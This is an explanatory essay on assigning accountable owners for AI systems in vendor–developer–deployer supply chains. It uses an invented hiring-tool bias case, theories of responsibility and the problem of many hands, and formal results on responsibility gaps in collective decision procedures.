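# Assigning accountable owners for AI systems when vendors, users and developers share responsibility

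## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI system?

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system concerns who must answer when the system does harm. This is harder to settle than for most products because several organisations usually contribute to one system. One company trains the underlying model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and one of its employees acts on the output. A common remedy is to require a named owner, a person or organisation designated in advance to answer for the system. But "answer for" can mean several things, and a rule that ensures one may not ensure the others.

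The following case is invented. In March, a developer, the organisation that trains a model, releases an update that does better on the developer's tests but also happens to give slightly more weight to recently acquired skills. A vendor, which builds and sells products based on other companies' models, has a tool that uses this model to score each CV against a job advertisement and rank the applicants. The vendor checked the tool for age bias last autumn, using the old version of the model. The tool adopts new versions automatically, and none of the contracts between the parties mentions retesting after an update. A logistics company uses the tool to hire a warehouse planner, which makes it the deployer, and has set it to show recruiters only the top 40 applicants. The recruiter, who is the user, receives 600 applications, works through the 40 she is shown and invites twelve people to interview.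 Several well-qualified applicants in their late fifties, with long experience and old certificates, ranked around 200th and get a standard rejection without anyone at the company having read their CVs.

Everyone involved can truthfully say they did their part. The developer released a better model, published notes on the change and did not know that anyone was using it to rank warehouse planners. The vendor tested for age bias and has not changed its own code since. The logistics company bought a tested product and told its recruiters to use their own judgement. The recruiter followed the procedure and could not see the 560 people below the cut-off.

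The direction of the bias was chosen for the example, and real models may well lean the other way. *BiasLab* (2026), which presents a framework for measuring bias in language models, tested ten models on statements about hiring older and younger workers. Nine leaned towards the older workers, mostly by a small margin, though agreeing with a statement about hiring is a different task from scoring a CV. The dispute in the example resembles a real case. Workday, which sells recruiting software, told a US court in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions" being challenged by rejected applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

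### Who knows what along the chain

The applicants are also part of the chain, at the far end. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call such a person the "recipient", meaning someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. Their other labels are easy to misread, because they call the vendor a "deployer" and the employer a "user", and the European Union's AI Act uses its own terms.

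How knowledge is divided among the parties matters more than their labels. Developers know the limits and typical failures of their models but not what customers will do with them. Vendors adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens, but are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The employer understands its own hiring best but may never hear of weaknesses that the developer or vendor has already found. Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy and some from ignorance, and some risks don't exist until the parts are combined.

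The invented case is of that last kind. A mild preference for recent skills, sorting by score, and a cut-off at 40 when 600 people apply are each defensible, but together they remove nearly everyone with an old certificate. Drawing on a review of research and regulation, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe real hiring software in a similar way in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. A program that reads CVs may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and threshold, so that each party believes it complies with the law while the whole system discriminates.

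They also argue that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, at least for a case like this one. The logistics company could feed in pairs of CVs that differ only in their dates and check which ones reach the top 40, without looking inside any component. But the test would not show the company which component to fix, or whom to ask to fix it.

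### Four senses of "responsible"

A lawyer, an engineer and an applicant may agree on all the facts and still disagree about who is responsible for the rejections. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Having caused the harm is the weakest of these senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count an actor as responsible in this sense if it was a cause, even if it wasn't the main one. They suggest a standard legal test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was jointly sufficient for the outcome. The update, the sorting, the cut-off and the recruiter's reliance on the list were together enough to shut out the older applicants, and the set would not have been enough without any one of them. All four parties therefore caused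 the harm. Strictly, the applicants did too, by applying. An investigator can use causation to decide where to look, but it is of very little help in deciding whom to hold to account.

Blameworthiness, or being a fitting target of moral blame, requires much more. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, able to choose otherwise, and able to foresee it. Porter and colleagues add that the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The recruiter caused the rejections, but she had no sign that the ranking had shifted in March, so she has an excuse. The vendor seems more blameworthy because it knew that its tool would adopt new models without testing, and a careful company might have guessed that an old bias check is weak evidence about a new model. Whether the vendor deserves blame depends on the details. Few people would hesitate to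 assign blame if a manager had refused an engineer's proposal for a new test in order to save a week, but the answer will often be a matter of degree.

Task responsibility is a duty, held in advance, to make sure that something is done or prevented. (Porter and colleagues use the wider term "role-responsibility", which covers tasks as well as moral and legal duties.) In the example, nobody had the task of testing the tool again after each update, and that omission probably explains more than any single person's conduct does. The task also has to be assigned well. Porter and colleagues want such a duty to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A clause telling the logistics company to "monitor for bias" would be hard to achieve if the tool hides everyone below the cut-off.

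Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without blame. An employer can be liable for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, and a manufacturer for a defective product, even if neither was careless. The logistics company might therefore owe the applicants compensation even though none of its directors is to blame.

The four senses are connected, and much confusion comes from assuming that settling one settles another. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for blame, and that finding the person who held the duty does not settle blame or liability either. Naming an owner assigns a task but leaves open who caused a harm, who is to blame and who is liable.

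### Someone to ask, and someone to answer

Responsibility in these senses applies to one party at a time. In a discussion of military teams that combine people and AI, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which instead treats responsibility as a relation between somebody who is responsible and those they are responsible to. Accountability in the strict sense is a relation of this type.

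The most relevant definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted to establish whether European Union officials and agencies were accountable, and found that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, regulator, parliament or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

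Bovens notes that some scholars would count reporting and debate as accountability even if nothing could come of them. He sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. But he uses the milder word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone and still gets people their money back.

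The definition requires a forum as well as an actor, but discussions of AI ownership tend to skip the forum. If the vendor posts a yearly fairness report on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability and not a form of it, since no particular body has to read the report and nobody can ask a follow-up question. If a rejected applicant of 57 writes to the logistics company, it can tell her that it used a tested product, but to find out what changed in March she must ask a vendor and a developer with whom she has no contract. Other applicants may not know to ask, since Sharma and Molamohammadi report that some candidates do not know that software is screening them.

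A forum can also exist but do its job badly. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish summaries, so it identifies who must act. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints.

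*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same definition with the AI system itself as the actor, and concludes that too many present systems fail it because people cannot question them, discuss their answers or impose a sanction. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues point out that the explanation may be plausible and have no necessary connection with how the model reached its output. The actor in the warehouse job therefore has to be one of the companies or someone who works for one.

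### What a named-owner requirement contains

A named-owner requirement is a law, standard or company rule that requires someone to designate in advance who is accountable for an AI system. It can name the owner, define their duty, give them the powers they need to carry it out, and set a consequence for failing to do so, but many rules only name the owner.

Suppose the logistics company names its head of recruitment as the owner of its ranking tool. So far, this only puts her name in a register. She also needs a duty, such as making sure somebody checks the ranking for age bias after every update, and the powers to carry it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a person who signs off an automated system's work in name only may provide no more than an "illusion of accountability", and that stepping in effectively takes enough information, time, authority and competence.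 The head of recruitment would therefore need notice of each update, time each week to run the check, permission to switch the tool off, and enough knowledge of statistics to read the result. If she failed in her duty, the consequence might be a fine, a lost bonus or difficult questions from the board.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where a person is designated as responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. They drew the concept from a review of research and 27 interviews with AI professionals. It came up in only three passages of the literature and three of the interviews, though they caution that such counts do not measure how common a condition is.

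An owner's powers, even broad ones, usually apply only within the organisation that grants them. The head of recruitment can stop using the tool, but she cannot prevent the developer's update, and she can delay its arrival in the tool only if the company's contract with the vendor allows it.

### Four tests

Whether a named owner does any good shows after something has gone wrong. Four tests apply at that point:

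1. Explanation: is there someone who must explain what happened to a forum entitled to ask?
2. Blame: is there someone who can fairly be blamed?
3. Repair: is there someone who must put the harm right or pay for it?
4. Prevention: was there someone who had both the duty and the power to prevent it?

A "no" on any of these tests is an accountability gap. The closest precedent for the list is *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), which argues that philosophers had treated at least four problems as one. It distinguishes gaps in culpability, in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum, and in "active responsibility", which is lacking when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. The explanation test covers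 the second and third gaps. The paper has no separate gap for repair because it treats compensation for victims as one of the things that attributing culpability achieves. Repair needs its own test because liability can exist without blame. For example, an insurer can pay every rejected applicant in full even though nobody has done anything blameworthy.

The word "fairly" in the blame test also matters, because organisations can nearly always find someone to blame. The obvious candidate is the recruiter, who made the last click.

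These tests give different results in the invented case. The logistics company may have to give an explanation that it does not have. The vendor is arguably to blame, and the case for blaming anyone else is weak. The logistics company probably has to repair the harm, because anti-discrimination law, at least in the American version that Sharma and Molamohammadi describe, assumes that employers control their whole hiring process. The prevention test fails because the vendor could have kept the old model until it had tested the new one, but no contract or rule gave it that task. If the logistics company had only put its head of recruitment's name in a register in January, a court or regulator would have known whom to call in, but the applicants would still have been ranked around 200th.

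## Why does responsibility get lost when many people contribute?

The warehouse case is a software version of an old problem in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that, if it goes badly, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of holding any one of them responsible "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold the most senior official responsible for everything or to hold everyone responsible together, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He instead defended personal responsibility, which depends on what each official caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

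### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

Holding the person at the top responsible often lets both that person and the other contributors off lightly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) repeats a complaint from his 1980 article about leaders who announce that they accept full responsibility. The announcement reassures the public that someone is in charge and makes the leader look brave, and it often ends the questions about everybody else. Political leaders typically suffer little for accepting responsibility in this way.

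A business leader may resign over wrongdoing without making clear who was behind it. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned when the company's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, but his resignation did not by itself reveal who had decided to cheat. According to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing.

Thompson acknowledges that holding only the organisation responsible avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and that the organisation is usually the party best able to pay compensation and make reforms. But he objects that this approach treats all members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each did. Individuals also bear many of the consequences of a penalty on the organisation, and individuals have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining organisations but thinks individuals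 should be held responsible too.

### When the excuses fail

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) adapts the standard view of responsibility to large organisations. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials can therefore excuse themselves by saying that they did not contribute to the outcome, that they acted in ignorance, or that they were compelled.

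People who say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" are denying that they caused the outcome. In an organisation the claim is often true, because people there are replaceable. Any of the recruiter's colleagues would have worked from the same list of 40. But if this excuse clears her, it would also clear any colleague who had done it instead, and nobody in the department would be responsible. Thompson therefore uses a different test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to bring it about. The recruiter is still one of the causes under this test.

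He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to name an individual who caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but much easier to find those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, discrimination against older applicants has causes in every company in the chain, while the failure to repeat the age test after the update can be traced to a handful of people.

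Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can't plead ignorance of a subordinate's specific mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because everyone was under pressure to finish quickly. By this standard, the vendor can't avoid responsibility by saying it didn't know that the March update favoured recent skills.

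"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Thompson compares officials to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, even though he didn't set the options. The logistics company could say that 600 applications forced it to use a cut-off. That may be true, but the company could still have asked someone to read 20 random CVs from below the cut-off, so the excuse reduces its responsibility without removing it.

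Thompson thinks that investigators who apply these tests carefully can find many more responsible individuals than people usually assume. But he also thinks the damage can be far greater than the sum of the individual faults, so blaming each person for their share may not account for all of it. For example, a vendor engineer who skipped one check would have been only slightly careless, but if hundreds of employers use the tool, thousands of applicants could lose a fair chance. This is mainly a problem for assigning blame and matters less for repair.

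### Four models of who answers

Bovens, whose definition of accountability requires an actor and a forum, also asked which actor should appear before the forum. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) he distinguished four models:

- **Corporate:** the organisation answers as if it were a person. The forum has one clear party to deal with, but a penalty may hurt staff who had no part in the failure.
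- **Hierarchical:** the person at the top answers for everyone below. This is simple, but that person may have known little about what went on at the bottom.
- **Collective:** every member answers for the whole. This may suit a small board, but in a large company it treats the engineer who raised the alarm like the one who ignored it.
- **Individual:** each person answers for their own contribution. This is the fairest of the four, but the forum has to reconstruct who did what, which is exactly what many hands make difficult.

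*Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish organisations that pay for clinical research, warns that if a whole team is responsible for putting research results into practice, the task may become nobody's responsibility.

All four models are easiest to apply inside a single organisation. In the warehouse case, a forum using the corporate model would first have to pick one of three companies. The hierarchical model doesn't obviously apply, because nobody is in charge of all three. The collective model assumes that the parties belong to the same group, and it isn't clear that a developer shares a group with a firm it has never heard of. The individual model still makes sense, but the forum would need records from all three companies.

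### Responsible together but not one by one

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). According to the definition quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. Failing to identify a culprit does not meet this definition, because there may still be one. One chapter puts the definitions into formal logic, which can also be used to prove whether a decision procedure always leaves someone responsible.

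A teaching example from TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands* shows why the collective half of the definition matters. A researcher studies a new fire-resistant material, and a designer hired by the director of a fire brigade uses it for firefighters' outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder, and the brigade's cleaner dies. The course concludes that none of the four people is responsible. That may be right, but the group doesn't seem responsible either, because the four might have had no idea of the danger even if they had pooled everything they knew. Unless somebody should have tested the material with washing powder, this looks more like an accident than a case of many hands.

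Van de Poel and his co-authors list five conditions for holding an individual responsible: causality, freedom to act, knowledge, wrongdoing and capacity. Van de Poel told Quartz that the conditions can be interpreted in different ways. Knowledge, for example, could mean that people knew something might go wrong or only that they could have known. Capacity also has more than one meaning. Quartz gives children and people with serious mental illness as examples of those who may lack it, while *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, treats it as having the means to act. The table applies the four conditions other than capacity to the warehouse case.

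| Party | Causality | Freedom to act | Knowledge | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released the update | Yes | Knew of the change, but not of this use | Probably none |
| Vendor | Let the tool adopt the update | Could have kept the old model | Should have known that updates can change rankings | Arguably, by not testing again |
| Logistics company | Set the cut-off at 40 | Could have set it elsewhere | Did not know of the update | Probably none |
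| Recruiter | Worked from the list | Very little | Had no sign of a change | None |

The vendor comes close to meeting every condition, so the case as told is probably not a problem of many hands in the strict sense, at least if a company counts as an individual. It would be one if the vendor had repeated its age test in March but looked only at average scores, and had reasonably judged the shift too small to matter. The developer had described the change in its notes, the vendor would have had the scores, and the logistics company knew about the cut-off. Nobody with only one of these facts could have foreseen what would happen, but anyone with all three could have. According to a passage Quartz quotes, a harm can be foreseeable to a group even though none of its members could reasonably have foreseen it.

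But the companies may not form a group at all. The book recognises organised groups, people acting jointly, and "occasional collections of agents", who have no common aim but whom one can reasonably expect to come together to prevent harm or do good. An AI supply chain fits the last category best, if it fits any. A developer with thousands of customers can hardly discuss each customer's hiring with them. However, contracts already link these companies, and a clause about retesting doesn't seem much to expect. The book's case study of such a collection is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community. It resembles an AI supply chain more closely than a government department does.

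The problem also has a forward-looking version. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes the backward-looking problem as arising when something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, and the forward-looking one as arising when people need to act together to get something done. In the warehouse case, the forward-looking problem was that nobody had the task of repeating the age test. If nobody had a duty to test, it is harder to say that anyone did wrong by not testing, so when a task left unassigned in March leads to harm in June, there may be nobody to blame.

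One solution is to give each task to whoever is best placed to do it. The reviewer objects that the best-placed party may have something more valuable to do. A more practical difficulty is that the vendor can test an update before it goes live, but only the logistics company knows its own cut-off. They would have to share the task, with the company sending its settings and the vendor running the test. The book expresses the hope that people who help develop a procedure for dividing responsibilities can agree on a fair division. The reviewer doubts this, because people with different moral theories may also disagree about what is fair. Among companies, bargaining power is probably the greater obstacle, since a small vendor can't dictate terms to a large developer.

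### What computers add

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to machine learning.

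Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at several levels of computing. Nobody in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Machine learning involves still more contributors. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another trains many versions of a model and picks the best, and a third monitors it in use. Bias can come in with the data and grow when developers choose between versions. When a vendor builds on another company's model, the many people who made that model have also contributed to the vendor's system.

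Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem rather than a limit on what anyone can know. This seems right for the warehouse case. If the vendor had kept a log of model versions, an investigator could rerun old CVs on both versions and see the ranking change.

Blaming bugs has become more plausible since 1996. Programmers have long treated some errors as unavoidable in software, and with statistical models some really are. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time in tests. If it does as well in clinics, its developers can say they expected its mistakes. If it does much worse, they may still blame a bug when the real cause was negligence. The vendor could similarly point out, correctly, that any ranking will put some good applicants too low, but that doesn't explain why so many of them had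 old certificates.

People scapegoat the computer when they say "the system" rejected an applicant. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet causes the injury but intends nothing. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) traces many gaps in responsibility to fragmentation among people and institutions rather than to any agency in the machine.

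"Ownership without liability" uses "owner" to mean a property owner. A software company can own a program outright and still use its terms of service to deny responsibility for what the program does. So owning an AI system in this sense is different from being its named owner, who is supposed to answer for it.

Cooper and colleagues add that many hands can also make it unclear who the forum is, meaning who is owed an explanation. The update put every older applicant at a disadvantage, but only some of them would otherwise have got an interview. It is hard to say whether the companies owe an explanation to all the older applicants or only to those who missed an interview because of the update.

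### Why Thompson wants new offices

In his later work, Thompson turns from responsibility for outcomes to responsibility for how an organisation works. He argues that after a failure, investigators should separate individuals' mistakes from faults in the structure. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this and another disaster follows, he writes, "we will know whom to blame", even if many people contributed to the disaster.

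Investigators need to establish who decided what, even if they don't want to punish anyone. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding this question. It blamed a "failure of imagination" and reported that "information was not shared", but neither statement shows which official's job needs to change. He accepts that a report can leave out people's names, as long as it identifies the decisions and the posts of those who made them.

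He insists that an organisation needs new offices, filled by people whose specific task is to oversee its structure, and that adding a line to existing job descriptions isn't enough. He supports this with the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 the rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission found mistakes at three companies: BP, Halliburton, which did the cementing, and Transocean, which ran the rig. Managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed, and supervisors had ignored early warnings about safety equipment. When the rig exploded, the workers didn't know who was in charge on it.

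Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, and none had overall authority. The main one, the Minerals Management Service, was responsible for both promoting offshore drilling and keeping it safe, and these duties conflicted. The agency was also corrupt, but Thompson argues that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if every official had been honest. The government later split the agency into three.

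The same thing could easily happen to the logistics company's head of recruitment. If the company adds "check the ranking for age bias" to her duties, it will compete with her existing duty to fill vacancies quickly. When she finds a problem and switches off the tool, her own team has to read 600 CVs. Someone with no vacancies to fill could switch it off more easily.

Thompson wants overseers to be independent enough that they cannot claim they had no choice, and to know the organisation well enough that they cannot claim ignorance. But these qualities conflict. The people who understand drilling best, for example, come from the industry and tend to see things its way. Thompson proposes adding another body with a different outlook, such as a citizens' advisory council that includes people who live near the drilling. He admits it is ironic to treat a problem of many hands by adding more hands,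 but argues that these would have a single, clearly defined job.

His cases illustrate the proposal but are weak evidence that it works. He calls them "illustrative sketches", and he doesn't show that drilling became safer after the government split the agency. In another case, the United States created a director of national intelligence after the 2001 attacks to be responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies, but never gave the director the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. The director would be an obvious person to blame for poor coordination, but that blame might well be unfair.

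### Who oversees the overseers, and in which company?

Thompson points out that many people shape an organisation's structure over many years, and some of them have left by the time it fails. The people who noticed a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He therefore proposes appointing overseers now instead of searching for the original designers. But whoever creates the overseers' posts may do it badly. A higher body could check on the overseers, but it would need checking too, and this chain has no natural end.

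Thompson offers two ways to avoid this. Overseers can work side by side, with rules about when they must consult each other and who prevails in a dispute. Or a higher body can have a different job from the one below it, so that it doesn't repeat the lower body's work. Both seem sensible, but someone still has to set up the arrangement and monitor it.

The proposal is also harder to apply across several companies. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this problem for automated cars, which are often developed by scattered networks with no clear hierarchy. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can easily determine in advance who has command responsibility, a superior's responsibility for subordinates, when the key people don't belong to one large organisation. In the warehouse case, each company could appoint an excellent overseer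 of its own structure, and the fault could still lie in how the three structures fit together.

Thompson's third case, the financial crisis that began in 2007, comes closest to an answer. Rating agencies gave high ratings to very risky securities, partly because the banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies. An agency that gave poor ratings risked losing its clients. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new issue of these securities. The banks would still have paid for ratings but could no longer have shopped around for a good one. The board would have had authority across many companies, and it would not have duplicated the agencies' work because it would not have rated securities itself.

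A board like the one proposed for rating agencies could assign testers to hiring tools, so that vendors couldn't choose who checked their products. It could also require a new test after each major update. No company in the chain could create such a board alone, because none has authority over the others. Creating one would probably take a law, and Congress dropped the rating-agency board from the final bill.

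## Which decision procedures always leave someone responsible?

Besides adding offices or boards to oversee a decision, a designer can change the decision procedure so that, whatever the outcome, at least one person could have prevented it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) show that for yes-or-no decisions, the only procedures that guarantee this are those that at some point leave the whole decision to one person.

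### What counts as being able to prevent something

A decision can be drawn as a tree that splits at each choice, with every path ending in yes or no. At each split, either one agent chooses or several choose at once without seeing each other's choices. With perfect information, everyone knows which earlier choices led to the present point.

An agent can guarantee an answer from a given point if it has a strategy that produces that answer whatever the others do. We can find the points from which an agent can guarantee "yes" by working backwards. The list starts with every endpoint where the answer is yes, and we add any earlier point where the agent has an action that can lead only to points already on the list. An agent is responsible for the actual answer if, at some point on the path taken, it could have guaranteed the opposite.

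The definition builds on the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt criticised in 1969. Few people in an organisation meet the definition, because few can guarantee anything, but it counts those who can as responsible however good their reasons were. It therefore covers only part of blameworthiness.

Naumov and Tao's first example is the launch of an American Minuteman II nuclear missile. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. If the missile flies, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it by refusing. If an enemy attacks and the president does not order a strike in return, the lack of a strike is a gap, meaning that no individual is responsible for it.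 An order from the president would not have guaranteed a strike, and neither officer could have guaranteed one either.

In the paper's example of a procedure without responsibility gaps, a university dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three academics, who vote by paper ballot. If the committee makes an unpopular decision, none of its members is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a different majority. The dean is responsible, because the dean could have settled the matter either way before handing it over.

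Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a given point if, from there, that person can guarantee either a yes or a no. If every path through the tree passes through such a point, the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", and the dictator may differ between paths. They prove that, with perfect information, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. A dictator on only some paths isn't enough. If two senators vote by paper ballot and the vice president breaks ties, the vice president is responsible after a tie, but nobody is responsible when the senators agree.

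A procedure with a dictator always leaves someone responsible, since the dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of what happened. To prove the converse, we look at the first point on any path where some agent can guarantee an answer. If there is no such point before the end, nobody is responsible for the answer. If the agent at that point can guarantee yes but not no, it can act to secure yes while the others act so that it never gains the power to guarantee no. The answer will then be yes, and nobody will be responsible for it. This agent could never have guaranteed no, nobody else could have done so while this agent could guarantee yes, and before this point nobody could guarantee either answer. So if a procedure always leaves someone responsible, the agent at that first point must be a dictator.

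The theorem holds only for decisions with two possible answers. Suppose instead that a vendor and a deployer must choose among three options: running an AI system, restricting it or shutting it down. The deployer strikes out one option and the vendor picks one of the other two. Whatever the outcome, the deployer could have prevented it by striking it out, so there are no responsibility gaps, but neither company can ever choose freely among all three options.

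### Two rules for an off switch

Now suppose that the vendor and the deployer must decide at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to shut down a harmful system. Under a joint rule, the system stops only if both act. If it keeps running, neither company is responsible, even if neither acted, because neither could have stopped it alone. Under a solo rule, either company can stop the system alone, so both are responsible if it keeps running.

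*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a real example of the joint rule. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible under the strict definition, because neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live.

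The solo rule closes this gap but creates another. Suppose the system was working properly and the vendor shut it down by mistake. The vendor could not have guaranteed that it would keep running, because the deployer might have stopped it too. Nobody is therefore responsible for the wrongful shutdown, whereas both companies would have been responsible under the joint rule.

If both companies keep some power over the switch, the designer has to choose which outcome will always have someone responsible for it. The missile procedure ensures that someone is responsible for a launch but can leave no one responsible for a failure to launch, which seems the right choice. For a hiring tool, a day's pause probably does less harm than a day of biased rankings, so the solo rule looks better. For a system that sends out ambulances, wrongly pausing it or wrongly leaving it running could kill people. The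 designer might then want an elected dictatorship, for example by giving the deployer the final say on weekdays and the vendor the final say at weekends.

A designer can check every case by hand when there are two companies, but this soon becomes impractical as the number grows. Jiang and Naumov show that there is no efficient general method for finding gaps in responsibility, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order.

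Having the companies act in turn helps a little. Under the joint rule, if the vendor goes first and votes to stop the system, the deployer can then stop it by voting the same way, and is responsible if it doesn't. If the vendor does nothing, the responsibility gap remains. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, would hold the vendor responsible for that gap, because its vote to stop would have ensured that somebody was responsible for whatever followed. They call this second-order responsibility. For instance, a reviewer who fails to review an assigned conference paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. There can be a gap at this level too, for example if the chair falls ill and nobody has appointed a replacement.

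Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, suggests that an ordinary gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and that a second-order gap often shows that leaders did not define the managers' roles properly. The unassigned age test in the warehouse case is harder to blame on managers because none of them had authority over all three companies.

### Not knowing which action would help

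So far, everyone has known what their actions would do. When Alice and Bob draw straws, Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for his choice, because he couldn't tell which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore also require that a responsible agent knew which action would have prevented the outcome.

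With this condition, the equivalence no longer holds. A procedure still has no gaps if every path passes through someone who can settle the matter either way and knows how. But some gap-free procedures have paths with no such person. Every path in a gap-free procedure must include someone who could settle the matter either way and knows how to get at least one of the two answers, though this isn't enough to rule out gaps. For example, if Bob may also give up instead of drawing, he knows how to lose but not how to win, and nobody is responsible if he loses.

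A named owner therefore needs information as well as power to be responsible. Suppose the logistics company's head of recruitment can choose between two versions of the ranking tool, one of them biased, and nobody has told her which. Her choice determines the outcome, but she isn't responsible if she picks the biased one. If she can test both versions first, she is responsible, because she knew that the strategy of testing them and using the fair one would have worked. The model fits Thompson's view that negligent ignorance is no excuse, as long as the tree includes the chance to find out.

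### When several people are responsible

Trouble can also arise when several agents are responsible for the same outcome, because each may blame the others or wait for them to act. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) studied procedures in which agents act one at a time and see all earlier choices. They showed that if such a procedure never leaves more than one agent responsible, it must be an elected dictatorship, in which the agents choose one of themselves to decide alone. With only two agents, one must be the dictator from the start. A vendor and a deployer who take turns will therefore share responsibility for at least one possible outcome unless one of them has sole power to decide.

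A procedure can have a dictator and still leave two agents responsible, so the reverse is not true. The US Congress, treated as a single agent, can either reject a bill or pass it and override any veto, so it is a dictator from the start. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The result also doesn't apply to simultaneous votes. For example, a majority vote of three people by paper ballot avoids leaving two of them responsible only because it never leaves anyone responsible.

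Sharing responsibility can also be a safeguard. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) set a standard that at least k agents must be responsible for every harmful outcome, with no requirement for harmless ones. If the only harm that counts is a faulty system continuing to run, the solo rule meets this standard for k = 2 when the companies act in turn. One careless or rogue company can't cause the harm alone, because the other can still press the switch. They also prove that if any way of dividing the decisions meets the standard, some way of dividing them among just k agents does too.

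### Contribution instead of control

The strict definition has some odd results. Mohsen and Naumov point out that if three people vote unanimously to kill a cat, none of them is responsible, because none could have saved it alone. Under the solo rule, the vendor also isn't responsible for a wrongful shutdown, even though it pressed the switch.

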